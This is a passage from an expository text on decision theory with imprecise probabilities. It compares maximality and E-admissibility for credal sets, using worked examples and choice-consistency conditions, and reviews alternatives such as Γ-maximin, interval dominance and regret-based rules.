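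If the agent adds every probability between 0.25 and 0.75 to its set, E-admissibility permits k, because k is the best act for probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. Maximality permits the same acts as before. If Y has higher expected utility than X on two probability functions, it also does on every weighted average of them, so adding the averages never changes a unanimous preference. An agent that uses maximality therefore chooses as if its credal set were convex, even when it is not.

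### Credal sets with missing edges

Closure matters because an option may be best only at a boundary point that the credal set leaves out. Schervish and colleagues give an example with infinitely many acts, where the credal set contains every probability of state 1 above 0.2, but not 0.2 itself. One act pays 0.2 for certain. The others pay more in state 1 and less in state 2. One of them pays 0.75 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and is better than the sure payment when the probability of state 1 is above about 0.27. Another pays about 0.52 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, and is better when the probability is above 0.24. For any probability above 0.2, some act in the family beats the sure payment, so the sure payment is not E-admissible. But it is maximal, because each of the other acts, and each mixture of them, falls below it when the probability is close enough to 0.2.

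Their other example needs only three acts but has three states. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities of the states. The agent is sure that p₁ is at most 1/3 and that p₂ is at most twice p₁. When p₁ is 0.2 or less, it is also sure that p₂ is strictly less than twice p₁. The resulting set is a triangle with part of one edge missing. The acts are a, which pays 0.2 in every state; b, which pays 1 in state 1 and nothing otherwise; and c, which pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2. Their expected utilities are:

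E(a) = 0.2

E(b) = p₁

E(c) = 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂

Act c is at least as good as a only when p₂ is at least 2p₁. Within the set, this happens only on the part of the edge where p₂ equals 2p₁ and p₁ is above 0.2, and there b is better than both a and c. So c is never best.

| Probabilities of the three states | In the set? | a | b | c | Even mixture of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.19, 0.71 | yes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
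| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | yes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

No mixture of a and b beats c on the whole set either. Act a alone only ties c at the point in the last row. Any mixture that gives b positive weight is worse than c at points very near the missing part of the edge, where p₁ is below 0.2 and b is worth less than a. So c is maximal even with all mixtures on the menu.

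If the agent adds the single point (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to its credal set, the three acts tie there, and c becomes E-admissible. The addition doesn't change the agent's preference between any two acts. It could do so only if one act were better than the other throughout the original set but only equal to it at the new point. The points at which two acts are equal form a straight line. A line that touches the triangle at (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) without crossing it must run along the edge, so the two acts would already have been equal at some points in the original set.

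Few if any practical decisions seem to depend on whether a credal set includes one boundary point, and the question never arises for an agent that describes its beliefs only with "at least" and "at most". The gap between 0.25 and 0.75 matters more. In both cases, the rules disagree because unanimous preference leaves out some information about the credal set. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) proves that a choice function satisfying a certain continuity condition is maximality for some set of probabilities if and only if its choices from pairs determine its choices from every larger menu.

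### Whether a credal set must be convex

Under E-admissibility, by contrast, an agent's choices from all finite menus determine its whole credal set, including any gaps. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing, for each probability function, a finite menu on which every option is E-admissible if and only if that function is in the set. For the probability 0.5, the menu consists of f, g and a sure payment of 0.5. The sure payment ties with f and g at 0.5 and is worse than one of them at every other probability. For the probability 0.25, the menu consists of f, an act that pays 1/3 in state 2, and a sure payment of 0.25. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) deals with the more realistic case in which only a finite list of the agent's choices is known.

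Levi has no use for this ability to detect gaps, because he holds that a rational agent's credal set has no gaps. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) notes in a footnote that Levi introduced E-admissibility only for convex sets. He argues that an agent torn between two opinions should leave open every compromise between them, and that averages are the natural compromises. If he is right, an agent that rejects a sure payment of 0.5 while accepting f and g has ruled out a probability of 0.5, so it should not also leave open 0.25 and 0.75.

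In the 2003 paper, Levi and his colleagues set the dispute aside by fixing a single utility function, where they took convexity to be uncontroversial. But in their later paper on coherent choice, Seidenfeld and colleagues object to convexity even there, using an example with two medical experts. A patient may have an allergy. Treatment 1 is worth 1 if the patient does not have it and 0 if they do, and treatment 2 is worth 0 if the patient does not have it and 1 if they do. A third plan is to use treatment 1 if the day is cloudy and treatment 2 if it is sunny, with 0.01 subtracted from the value of the outcome. Expert 1 gives the allergy a probability of 0.4 and sunshine 0.2, and expert 2 gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Both experts consider the weather and the allergy independent.

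| Plan | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Let the weather decide | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert thinks the weather plan is best, so it isn't E-admissible if the credal set contains only their two opinions. If the set must be convex, the plan is E-admissible because it is best according to the average of their opinions. Seidenfeld and colleagues think this is absurd, since both experts agree that the weather is medically irrelevant. Maximality permits the plan either way, because neither treatment is better than the plan according to both experts.

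The example shows that some agents have good reason to hold a credal set with gaps, but not that everyone who hears two opinions should. The average makes the weather relevant to the allergy, which has probability 0.56 on a sunny day instead of 0.5. This makes sense if the agent thinks that one of the experts is right but doesn't know which, because sunshine is then evidence that expert 2, who expected it, is right. An agent that thinks the experts are equally likely to be right should be willing to pay 0.01 for that evidence. But an agent convinced that the weather has no bearing on the allergy cannot accept the average.

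When credal sets are closed and convex and menus include all mixtures, the two rules never differ, so Levi and Walley disagree only about menus that lack some mixtures. For Seidenfeld and his co-authors, the rules can also differ when the agent is free to randomise, as they do over act k and the weather plan.

### Whether the agent can randomise

If an agent can choose any mixture of its options, the two rules agree whenever the credal set is closed and convex. But a mixture is an option only if the agent has a device whose odds it knows and whose outcome has no connection with the states, and only if the agent abides by the result. Seidenfeld describes an agent that can watch a fair coin land and then choose between h and the mixture, which gives f on heads and g on tails. Once the coin has landed heads, the mixture is f, and f and h are unranked, so both rules permit the agent to take h.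 The toss is worth 0.5 only to an agent that can bind itself beforehand, for instance by letting a machine place the bet.

Randomising may be unavailable for other reasons. The office manager who must hire one of three candidates may not be allowed to choose by lot, even though, on each of the manager's utility functions, a coin toss between the two specialists would have higher expected utility than hiring the weak compromise candidate. An agent that faces the same menu many times can alternate between f and g instead of tossing a coin, but many choices come only once.

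The payoffs are utilities, so they already reflect how much the agent dislikes ordinary risk. An even chance of 1 or 0 is worth 0.5 to it by definition, so the safety of h is no further reason to prefer it to the toss. The agent's remaining worry is that the probability of state 1 might be unfavourable, and the toss removes this worry because its expected payoff is the same in both states.

If the agent can randomise, maximality excludes h too, and if not, the agent has no option that beats h. The mixture does not show in either case that maximality gives a wrong answer about the options the agent has. Troffaes's argument against the sure payment of 2.35 is strong when the agent can use his lottery, but in that case maximality already excludes the payment.

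Seidenfeld and colleagues reply with the axiom that an option excluded when mixtures are available must also be excluded when they are not. Maximality violates this axiom, but a defender of maximality can reasonably reject it, since h might well become acceptable once the only thing better than it is removed. If the agent cannot randomise, the case against h must rest on Levi's principle that a permissible option must be best on some permissible view, or on what happens over a series of choices.

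### Computing the permitted options

When the credal set is defined by linear inequalities, such as "the probability of state 1 is at least 0.25", a computer can test both rules by linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The variables are the probabilities of the states. Testing X for maximality takes one program for each rival, to find the lowest value over the credal set of the rival's expected utility minus X's. Testing X for E-admissibility takes a single program, which has the credal set's constraints plus one for each rival, requiring X's expected utility to be at least as high as the rival's.

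For h to be at least as good as f, p must be at most 0.4, and for h to be at least as good as g, p must be at least 0.6. The program for E-admissibility requires a single p to meet both conditions, so it has no solution, while the test for maximality checks them separately and allows a different p for each.

Every E-admissible option is maximal, so to save work, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) recommends testing for maximality first and running the E-admissibility test only on the options that pass. In the coin example, this leaves four of the six bets for the second test. The linear method does not work for every credal set. Independence between two events is not a linear constraint, so an agent that insists on it, as Seidenfeld and colleagues want to allow, needs a harder search unless its credal set is a short list of functions that a computer can check one by one.

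Jansen and colleagues combine the two tests in one linear program. For each rival of X, the program needs a probability function on which X is worth at least as much as that rival, and it limits how far apart these functions may be. The distance between two functions is the sum, over all states, of the differences between the probabilities they give. A limit of zero forces all the functions to be the same, so the program tests for E-admissibility. It tests for maximality when the limit is large enough to have no effect, and limits in between give a graded rule. Act h needs one function with p at 0.4 or below and another with p at 0.6 or above, so it passes when the limit is at least 0.4. If h were worth 0.45, a limit of 0.2 would be enough.

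Jansen and colleagues compare this to a politician who consults a panel of experts and sets a limit on how much the experts whose opinions support a choice may disagree. They use the method to choose between two maximal acts with the same worst-case expected utility, favouring the one that passes at the lower limit. But neither rule specifies the limit, and small differences in it can change which acts pass.

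An E-admissible option may be best on only a small part of the credal set. In the coin example, bet 1 is best only when the probability of heads is between 2/3 and 0.70, but E-admissibility permits it and excludes the sure payment of 2.35. The expected utility of the sure payment is never more than 0.53 below that of the best bet, whereas bet 1 falls 1.76 short when the probability of heads is 0.28.

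## How each rule behaves when the menu changes

Some philosophers count it against E-admissibility that it permits choosing h when the only alternative is f, or when the only alternative is g, but not when both are available. Economists have proposed conditions on how a sensible chooser should respond when a menu grows or shrinks, several of them in Sen's work on social choice. These conditions help to show what, if anything, is wrong with E-admissibility.

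C(A) is the set of options that a rule permits on menu A. A ⊆ B means that everything on menu A is also on menu B, and A ∪ B is the menu that combines the two.

### Alpha, beta and gamma

Sen's property alpha concerns smaller menus. An option that is permissible on a large menu must also be permissible on any smaller menu that includes it:

Alpha: if X ∈ C(B), X ∈ A and A ⊆ B, then X ∈ C(A)

Bradley gives the example of a diner who chooses chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then switches to steak on hearing that the fish has run out. She wasn't going to order the fish, so it is odd that losing it changes her mind.

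Both rules satisfy alpha. If nothing on B has higher expected utility than X for every probability function in the credal set, then nothing on A does either. And if X is best on B for some probability function in the set, it is best on A for the same function.

Beta concerns larger menus. If two options are both permissible on a small menu, adding more options must leave both permissible or neither:

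Beta: if X, Y ∈ C(A) and A ⊆ B, then X ∈ C(B) if and only if Y ∈ C(B)

Both rules fail beta. They permit both f and g when these are the only options. If we add an act that pays 0.01 more than f in each state, both rules exclude f, because the new act is better on every member of the credal set. But they still permit g, because when the probability of state 1 is 0.25, g is worth 0.75, far more than the new act.

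This is the small-improvement test restated for menus. An agent that satisfied beta would have to treat f and g as tied, so anything that beat one would beat the other. Bradley follows the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in holding that beta makes sense only for someone who judges all options on a single scale, and he doesn't count its failure against a rule. His illustration, which comes from the economist Robert Sugden, is less convincing. Of two racing cars, one is faster and wins when they race alone, while the other is more manoeuvrable and wins when more cars are on the track. Beta doesn't apply, because the two-car race has only one winner. The manoeuvrable car wins the larger race and loses the smaller one, which violates alpha, a condition Bradley accepts.

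Gamma is about combining menus. An option that is permissible on each of two menus must be permissible when they are put together:

Gamma: if X ∈ C(A) and X ∈ C(B), then X ∈ C(A ∪ B)

Maximality satisfies gamma. If no option on menu A is unanimously preferred to X, and no option on menu B is, then no option on the combined menu is. E-admissibility violates gamma, as its verdicts on h show.

A rule that satisfies both alpha and gamma permits an option on a finite menu exactly when it permits that option against each of the others alone. Alpha guarantees that an option permitted on the whole menu is also permitted in each pair, and gamma guarantees the converse. If an agent follows such a rule, its choices from larger menus therefore reveal nothing beyond what its choices from pairs reveal.

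### Shortlisting in stages

A further condition, which takes its name from the control theorist Mark Aizerman, concerns deleting options that a rule has already excluded. Doing so must not make any other excluded option permissible:

Aizerman's condition: if C(B) ⊆ A ⊆ B, then C(A) ⊆ C(B)

Both rules satisfy it on finite menus. For maximality, suppose that X is on A and that some option on B is unanimously preferred to X. If that option isn't maximal on B, another option on B is unanimously preferred to it, and so on until we reach a maximal one. By transitivity, that maximal option is unanimously preferred to X. It is also on A, because A contains every maximal option on B, so X is not maximal on A either.

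For E-admissibility, suppose that X is best on menu A for a probability function p, and let Z be best on menu B for p. Then Z is E-admissible on B, so Z is on menu A. X is therefore worth at least as much as Z under p, which makes X best on B too.

The condition can fail on infinite menus. Seidenfeld and colleagues give the example of a menu containing every sure payment from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Every payment is worse than a larger one on the menu, so neither rule permits any of them. If the agent deletes every payment except 0.5, that payment becomes permissible. They avoid the problem by requiring menus to be closed.

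Together, alpha and Aizerman's condition allow an agent to make a shortlist in stages. It can split a menu into parts, keep everything the rule permits from each part, and apply the rule again to what remains. The result is the same as if it had applied the rule to the whole menu at once:

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B))

In Troffaes's coin example, suppose the agent first compares bets 1, 4 and 5, and separately compares bets 2, 3 and 6. Both rules reject only bet 4. Bet 6 survives because it is the best of its group when the probability of heads is close to 0.70. When the agent then compares the five survivors, both rules reject bet 6 because bet 1 is better, and E-admissibility also rejects bet 5. Maximality therefore permits bets 1, 2, 3 and 5, and E-admissibility permits bets 1, 2 and 3, the same bets each rule permits on the full menu.

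This works only if the agent keeps every permissible option at each stage. An agent that follows E-admissibility but picks just one option at a time could choose h over f and then h over g, ending up with an act that is not E-admissible on the full menu.

| Condition | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | satisfies | satisfies |
| Beta | fails | fails |
| Gamma | satisfies | fails |
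| Aizerman's condition, on finite menus | satisfies | satisfies |

### Whether g should matter to h

Only gamma separates the two rules in the table, and the objection that E-admissibility depends too much on context comes down to it:

1. Act h is permissible when the only alternative is f.
2. Act h is permissible when the only alternative is g.
3. An option that is permissible on each of two menus is permissible on the two combined.
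4. So h is permissible when both f and g are available.

E-admissibility denies the conclusion. Both sides accept the first two premises, because the rules agree on pairs, so the argument depends on gamma.

Bradley finds gamma intuitive. Someone who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should choose steak when all three are on the menu. His counterexample to E-admissibility involves a coin about whose bias the agent knows nothing. One bet wins 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails, another does the reverse, and the agent can also refuse to bet. E-admissibility allows the agent to refuse when only one of the bets is on offer, whichever it is, but requires it to take one of them when both are.

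The failure of gamma also gives some power to whoever writes the menu. Someone who wants to stop the agent from choosing h over f can add g, and the agent may then no longer choose h, even though it does not prefer g to h. Under maximality, a new option can exclude h only if it is better than h on every member of the credal set.

A defender of E-admissibility can reply that g matters because, whatever the probability of state 1, either f or g is better than h. When f is the only alternative, the agent may take h because the probability of state 1 might be below 0.4. But in that case g is better than h, as Levi points out. Adding g therefore removes the only reason for taking h, even though g is not better than h when the probability of state 1 is high.

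On this view the agent excludes h because it judges that either f or g is better than h. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* interprets all choice functions in this way, so excluding an option means judging that at least one of the others is better, without necessarily knowing which. For example, an agent might be sure that a coin is strongly biased but have no idea in which direction. If state 1 is heads, it can express this by excluding a sure payment of 0.6 from a menu that also contains f and g. Under E-admissibility, this means that its credal set contains no probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. Under maximality, the agent could exclude the payment only if it preferred f to it or preferred g to it, and it has neither preference. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* starts from lists of exclusions like this one.

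Gamma rules out such statements because it rests on the assumption that any reason for excluding an option comes from a single alternative. Maximality rests on the same assumption, so someone who doubts maximality has no reason to grant that assumption. The steak example does not help, because a diner who ranks steak above both fish and chicken has a best dish, which E-admissibility would also permit. The agent does not rank h above the alternatives in this way, and has only failed to rule it out in each of two comparisons, on grounds that conflict with each other.

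In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) argues that rational choice with unknown probabilities should aim at robustness, and that robust choice is "intrinsically context-dependent" and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. If he is right, failing gamma is not a fault in itself. E-admissibility's dependence on context is also limited, since it still satisfies alpha and Aizerman's condition. Adding options never makes an excluded one permissible, and the verdict on a finite menu does not depend on the order in which the agent considers the options.

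The bets on the coin remain the hardest case for E-admissibility. An agent that knows nothing about the coin does nothing obviously foolish by declining both bets, and Levi's principle that a permissible option must be best on some view is much less obvious than the conclusion it is meant to support. The objection counts against E-admissibility but doesn't show that it is inconsistent.

### Axioms for coherent choice

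Seidenfeld and colleagues work in the other direction, asking which axioms lead to coherent choice, their more general version of E-admissibility. They take four axioms about preferences between pairs of options, which Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann used in 1963 to derive expected utility, and adapt them to choices from menus.

Alpha and a version of Aizerman's condition replace Ordering. With these two axioms, one can define a preference between menus, where menu B is better than menu A if the rule permits nothing from A when all the options on both menus are available. In the running example, the menu of f and g is better than the menu containing only h, although neither f alone nor g alone is better than h. This relation is transitive but not complete.

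The second axiom has two parts. Independence (2a) applies the familiar condition to menus, so mixing every option on two menus with the same further option, in the same proportion, does not change which menu is better. Mixtures (2b), the axiom from the last section, requires that an option excluded when mixtures are available stay excluded when they are not.

The third axiom is a form of continuity. Suppose one sequence of menus converges to A and another to B, and each menu in the first sequence is better than its counterpart in the second. Then any menu better than A must be better than B, and any menu worse than B must be worse than A. The fourth axiom concerns weak dominance. An excluded option must stay excluded when another option is replaced by one that pays at least as much in every state, or when another option is deleted while an option that weakly dominates the deleted one remains.

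Seidenfeld and colleagues use Mixtures, the axiom that maximality fails, to prove that every permissible option must be best for some probability function. In the case of h, the steps are these:

1. Tossing a fair coin between f and g is worth 0.5 in each state, which is more than h, so the agent must reject h when the toss is the only alternative.
2. By alpha, it must reject h from the larger menu that contains f, g, h and all their mixtures.
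3. By Mixtures, it must reject h from the menu of f, g and h.

A defender of maximality accepts every step of the argument except the last. Bradley asks why someone choosing from a menu should care that an act would be a bad choice from a larger one. Aizerman's condition can't be used to answer him, because it covers only removing options that the rule already excludes, and both rules permit the coin toss on the larger menu.

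The best defence of Mixtures is that the toss adds no new reason against h. At any probability, the toss is worth the average of f and g, so it beats h only where f or g does. This is persuasive if one assesses reasons separately at each probability. Maximality instead rules out h when a single option beats it at every probability, and only the toss does.

According to the theorem, any agent that uses coherent choice satisfies all the axioms. Conversely, if an agent's choices satisfy the axioms, some set of probability and utility pairs represents those choices, but the utilities may be slightly irregular, with a prize worth a little more in one state than in another. Seidenfeld and colleagues call these utilities "almost state-independent". For any tolerance, however small, the set contains a pair for which the value of each prize varies across states by no more than that tolerance, except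 on states whose total probability is also no more than that tolerance. They also give an extra condition under which the agent's choices come from a set of probabilities with ordinary, state-independent utilities.

Both rules have axiomatic foundations. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that their 1995 theory of pairwise preferences can serve as an axiomatic basis for maximality. *Archimedean Choice Functions* derives E-admissibility from the same coherence and continuity conditions as maximality, but replaces the condition that choices from pairs determine all others with a version of Mixtures. Imposing both the pairs condition and Mixtures leaves only expected utility with a single probability function. An agent with several probability functions must therefore give up one of the two conditions, and the axioms do not determine which.

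### Paying for an irrelevant coin

De Bock and De Cooman's *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* gives an argument that seems to settle the matter without assuming Mixtures. It starts from the principle behind the weather plan in the medical example. If an agent believes that one event has nothing to do with another, the agent shouldn't pay to have the first event decide which of two gambles it takes when both gambles depend only on the second.

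As a condition on choice, the principle requires that when gambles X and Y are both available, the agent reject the option of getting X if the irrelevant event happens and Y if it doesn't, minus some positive amount. This must hold for every pair of gambles on the second event and every positive amount, however small.

Maximality violates this condition in the running example. Let the irrelevant event be a fair coin landing heads, and let the third option give f on heads and g on tails, minus 0.01. This option is worth 0.49 whatever the probability of state 1. Act f does not beat it when that probability is 0.25, and g does not beat it when the probability is 0.75, so maximality permits it. E-admissibility excludes it because at every probability, at least one of f and g is worth 0.5 or more.

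The general proof relies on a description of all choice rules that meet the coherence and continuity conditions in De Bock's earlier work. Each rule uses one or more closed convex credal sets and permits an option if it is maximal for at least one of them. Maximality uses a single set, while E-admissibility uses sets that each contain just one probability function. Seidenfeld's principle has to hold for each set separately. If any set contained two functions that gave the second event different probabilities, it would leave some pair of gambles on that event unranked, and a coin toss between them at a small enough cost would be maximal, as in the example. So each set must give the event a single probability, and the agent's choices among gambles on it must follow E-admissibility.

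Besides the coherence and continuity conditions, the argument needs only one irrelevant event, such as an ordinary coin landing heads, that the agent would bet on at some odds and against at some odds. De Bock and De Cooman use the example of a coin they flip in Ghent, which they assume has no effect on whether Seidenfeld has pickled herring for breakfast. Anyone who accepts the principle for that coin must use E-admissibility for bets about the herring. De Bock and De Cooman call this "a very curious and amazingly strong result".

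They suspect that the principle is too strong, and at least one of them is not convinced by it. They ask why an agent that cannot rank X and Y must rank the coin-based option below X or below Y. Their suspicion seems right. An agent that pays 0.01 for the toss need not think the coin carries information about the state. It may be paying for an option whose value does not depend on a probability it can't determine, and it would not pay if it had a free coin of its own. The principle is plausible as a rule about paying for evidence, but it also forbids paying to avoid dependence on such a probability.

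However, the protection lasts only until the coin lands. The agent then holds either f less 0.01 or g less 0.01, and it could have had the same act without the 0.01 deduction. Whether it has made a mistake depends on whether we judge its plan before the toss or the act it ends up with.

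## Other rules for choosing without a best option

Neither maximality nor E-admissibility determines whether the agent should take f or g. Several other rules for credal sets give more definite recommendations, usually based on how badly an option might turn out. One recommends h, which E-admissibility forbids.

### Γ-maximin

Γ-maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. The Γ is the letter many authors use for the credal set and is unrelated to Sen's property gamma.

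In the running example, f and g may each be worth as little as 0.25, while h is always worth 0.4. Γ-maximin therefore permits only h, the one option that E-admissibility excludes.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) illustrates the appeal of Γ-maximin with a version of a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People first choose between a bet that pays 10 if the ball drawn is red and a bet that pays 11 if it is black and 1 otherwise. They then choose between a bet that pays 1 if the ball is black and 11 otherwise and a bet that pays 10 if it is black or yellow. Many take the bet on red in the first case and the bet on black or yellow in the second. If the payoffs are utilities, the first choice maximises expected utility only if the urn holds at most 21 black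 balls, and the second only if it holds at least 39. No single probability of drawing black makes both choices maximise expected utility, but Γ-maximin requires both, because each of the popular bets has a known chance of winning. E-admissibility and maximality permit both choices but do not require them.

Γ-maximin ranks options by their lowest expected utility, so it satisfies Ordering and therefore alpha, beta and gamma. Troffaes proves that it permits only maximal options, because if Y has higher expected utility than X under every member of a closed credal set, Y's lowest expected utility is also higher than X's. In his coin example, it chooses the sure payment of 2.35, the only option on which maximality and E-admissibility disagree.

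Γ-maximin violates Independence. It is indifferent between f and g, which are both worth 0.25 in the worst case, so Independence requires it to stay indifferent when each is mixed evenly with g. But the even mixture of f and g is worth 0.5 under every probability in the set, while mixing g with itself gives g, which is worth 0.25 in the worst case. The mixture of f and g does better because the least favourable probability for f is the most favourable one for g. Mixing can even reverse a preference. Γ-maximin prefers h to f, but it prefers an even mixture of f and g to an even mixture of h and g, which is worth 0.325 at worst. Violating Independence can also lead an agent to pay to avoid free information.

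Bradley gives a case where the focus on the worst case looks excessive. An agent knows nothing about a coin's bias. One bet pays 1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays 1 only if the next ten tosses all do. Both are worth 0 if the coin never lands heads and 1 if it always does, so Γ-maximin treats them as equal, although the first bet wins whenever the second does. If the ten-toss bet pays a tiny bonus whatever happens, Γ-maximin requires the agent to take it. Maximality and E-admissibility permit the improved bet but don't require it.

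Other rules that use the same two numbers also have trouble distinguishing Bradley's bets. Γ-maximax chooses the option with the highest best case, which is f or g. A compromise modelled on a rule of the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, but the evidence about the states does not determine the weight. In the running example, this rule chooses h when the weight on the worst case is above 0.7, and f or g when it is lower.

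Γ-maximin also responds oddly to better information. If the credal set shrinks to the probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55, f and g each have an expected value of at least 0.45, and the rule permits them instead of h. Under maximality and E-admissibility, shrinking the credal set can remove permitted options but never add any. This is as much a difference in purpose as a fault, since Γ-maximin chooses the safest option, and which option is safest depends on which probabilities the agent has ruled out.

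### Interval dominance

Interval dominance rejects an option only if its maximum expected utility is below the minimum expected utility of some other option. In the running example, h has the largest minimum, 0.4, and no act has a maximum below that, so the rule permits all three acts.

Interval dominance is more permissive than maximality because it compares one option's best case with another's worst case, even when the two cases arise under different probabilities. As stated, it permits an act that pays 0.1 less than f in each state, because the two acts' ranges of expected payoffs overlap. Troffaes avoids this result by deleting dominated options first. Bet 6 in the coin example survives the deletion because it pays slightly more than bet 1 on heads. Interval dominance then permits bet 6, although bet 1 has a higher expected payoff under every probability in the credal set.

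Interval dominance also violates Independence. A sure payment of 0.8 dominates f, whose highest value is 0.75. Independence then requires an even mixture of the payment and f to dominate f, since mixing f with itself gives f. But the mixture's lowest value is 0.525, which is below 0.75, so it does not dominate f.

The rule is mainly useful for reducing computation. For n options it needs only 2n expected utilities, which is 12 for the six bets, while maximality needs 30. Every maximal option passes the test, so an agent can use it to discard poor options before applying either of the stricter rules.

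### Security and regret

The usual version of Levi's two-stage rule first deletes every option that is not E-admissible and then applies Γ-maximin to the rest. When f, g and h are all available, the first stage deletes h, and the rule permits both f and g because they are equally secure. When only f and h are available, both are E-admissible, and the rule permits only h because it is more secure. The rule therefore violates alpha, since removing g makes f impermissible.

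Bradley gives an example without ties, again with a coin about which the agent knows nothing. Bet t pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and bet u pays 3 either way. The two-stage rule chooses u because its worst case is better. Now add bet v, which loses 1 on heads and pays 8 on tails. At every probability of heads, t or v has an expected value above 4, so u is no longer E-admissible. The rule then chooses t, which has a better worst case than v. Adding v therefore switches the agent from u to t, even though the agent doesn't take v.

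Levi's defence of excluding h also applies to u, which is not best on any view once v is available. But E-admissibility alone would have let the agent choose t even before v was added. The two-stage rule forbids t as too risky, then requires it once a riskier bet is available. That is harder to accept than a failure of gamma. Nehring's argument that robust choice depends on context could excuse it, but only by giving up alpha, which both main rules satisfy.

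A rule based on regret violates alpha in the opposite way. For each probability in the credal set, it calculates how far each option falls short of the best option on the menu, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Between f and h, the rule chooses f, which falls short by at most 0.15, while h falls short by up to 0.35. Between g and h, it chooses g for the same reason. When all three are available, f and g each fall short by up to 0.5, so it chooses h, which it rejects in both pairs.

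### Picking and choosing

An agent picks when it takes one of several options without a reason to take it over the others, as a shopper takes one of many identical tins from a shelf. It chooses when it acts on its reasons for and against each option. If two options are tied, the agent loses nothing by picking. If they are unranked, it may lose something. For example, an agent that picks f over g gives up 0.5 in expected utility if the probability of state 1 is 0.25.

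*The Act of Choice* holds that deciding between options one cannot rank "does not amount to mere picking", because the agent still deliberates. People often have several options that look good and too little time to work out which is best. This account fits the person choosing between law and philosophy in Chang's example better than it fits the shopper. But deliberation need not produce a ranking, and someone who has weighed both careers and still can't rank them must settle on one anyway.

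This suggests a milder reading of Levi's second stage, on which security is only a way to choose among permitted options. Rationality then requires only E-admissibility, so f is permissible when the options are f and h. The agent has a habit of taking the safer act. Its choice still changes when g is added, but it breaks no rule, because every act it takes is E-admissible.

### Degrees of E-admissibility

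Jansen and colleagues propose other ways to narrow down the options. Their graded rule limits how far the probabilities supporting an option may differ. In their example of it, the credal set contains every probability of state 1 from 0.3 to 0.8, and the menu adds a fourth act, j, which pays 0.6 in state 1 and 11/35 (about 0.314) in state 2. Γ-maximin permits both h and j because each has a lowest expected value of 0.4, but neither is E-admissible.

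| Limit on the distance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule permit h? | no | no | no | yes |
| Does the rule permit j? | no | yes | yes | yes |

Act j is at least as good as f when the probability of state 1 is 0.44 or less, and at least as good as g when it is about 0.533 or more. These ranges are about 0.093 apart, and the distance is twice that, about 0.187, because it counts the change in the probabilities of both states. Act h needs a limit of 0.6 here instead of 0.4, because it matches j only at a probability of 0.3 and matches g only at 0.6 or above.

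Jansen and colleagues suggest that j is therefore preferable to h. That seems right, but we don't need the graded rule to show it, because j is worth at least as much as h on every member of the credal set, and more on all but one. The rule would be more useful for comparing two acts that each did better than the other on part of the set.

One rule compares E-admissible options by their extent, the size of the set of probabilities on which each is best. With this credal set, f is best from 0.5 to 0.8 and g from 0.3 to 0.5, so f has an extent of 0.3 and g an extent of 0.2. In Troffaes's example, the rule would favour bet 3, which has an extent of about 0.27, compared with 0.12 for bet 2 and 0.03 for bet 1. This is a reasonable way to settle on one bet, but it treats equal stretches of the credal set as equally important. An agent that has declined to spread exact probabilities over the set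 has no obvious reason to accept that.

### Whether a rule would recommend itself

Pettigrew and his co-authors test rules differently. Suppose an agent does not know which decision it will face, but must settle in advance what it would choose in each. They call such a plan a picking strategy. A rule is self-undermining if, when used to choose among picking strategies, it forbids every strategy that follows it. They compare this with the philosopher David Lewis's remark about a consumer magazine that recommends a rival and rates itself unacceptable. They hold that no self-undermining rule can be correct, but passing the test proves little, since a rule that permits everything passes.

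If an agent maximizes expected utility with a single probability function in every decision, its average expected utility over all the decisions is also the highest possible.

The running example shows how other rules can fail. Suppose a fair coin, unconnected with the states, determines whether the agent will face a choice between f and h or a choice between g and h. It has four strategies:

| If the choice is f or h | If the choice is g or h | Value at 0.25 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.75 |
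|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | g | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f | h | 0.325 | 0.45 | 0.575 |
| h | g | 0.575 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| h | h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Γ-maximin requires h in either decision. But among strategies, it requires taking f in one decision and g in the other, which has the best worst case. It therefore forbids taking h in both, the only strategy that follows the rule in each decision. This is the same violation of Independence, with uncertainty about which decision the agent will face in place of a chance device. Levi's two-stage rule fails in the same way, because it also requires h from each pair, and taking h in both is not E-admissible among the four strategies.

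E-admissibility permits h in either decision but not the strategy of taking h in both, because one choice is justified only by a probability below 0.4 and the other only by a probability above 0.6. Maximality also forbids that strategy, since taking f in one decision and g in the other is better at every probability. Both rules permit the other three strategies, so neither is self-defeating.

Pettigrew and colleagues find that Γ-maximin is self-undermining for some kinds of uncertainty about which decision the agent will face. E-admissibility permits only strategies that are almost certain to maximise expected utility for one fixed probability function. Maximality does the same when the agent has exact probabilities over a broad enough range of decisions. If the agent is sure which decision it will face, the result for maximality does not apply, and maximality lets it plan to take h from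 the menu of f, g and h. An agent that might face many different decisions can offset a risk in one against a risk in another, much as it could by randomising, and Walley's theorem suggests that maximality and E-admissibility should then agree.

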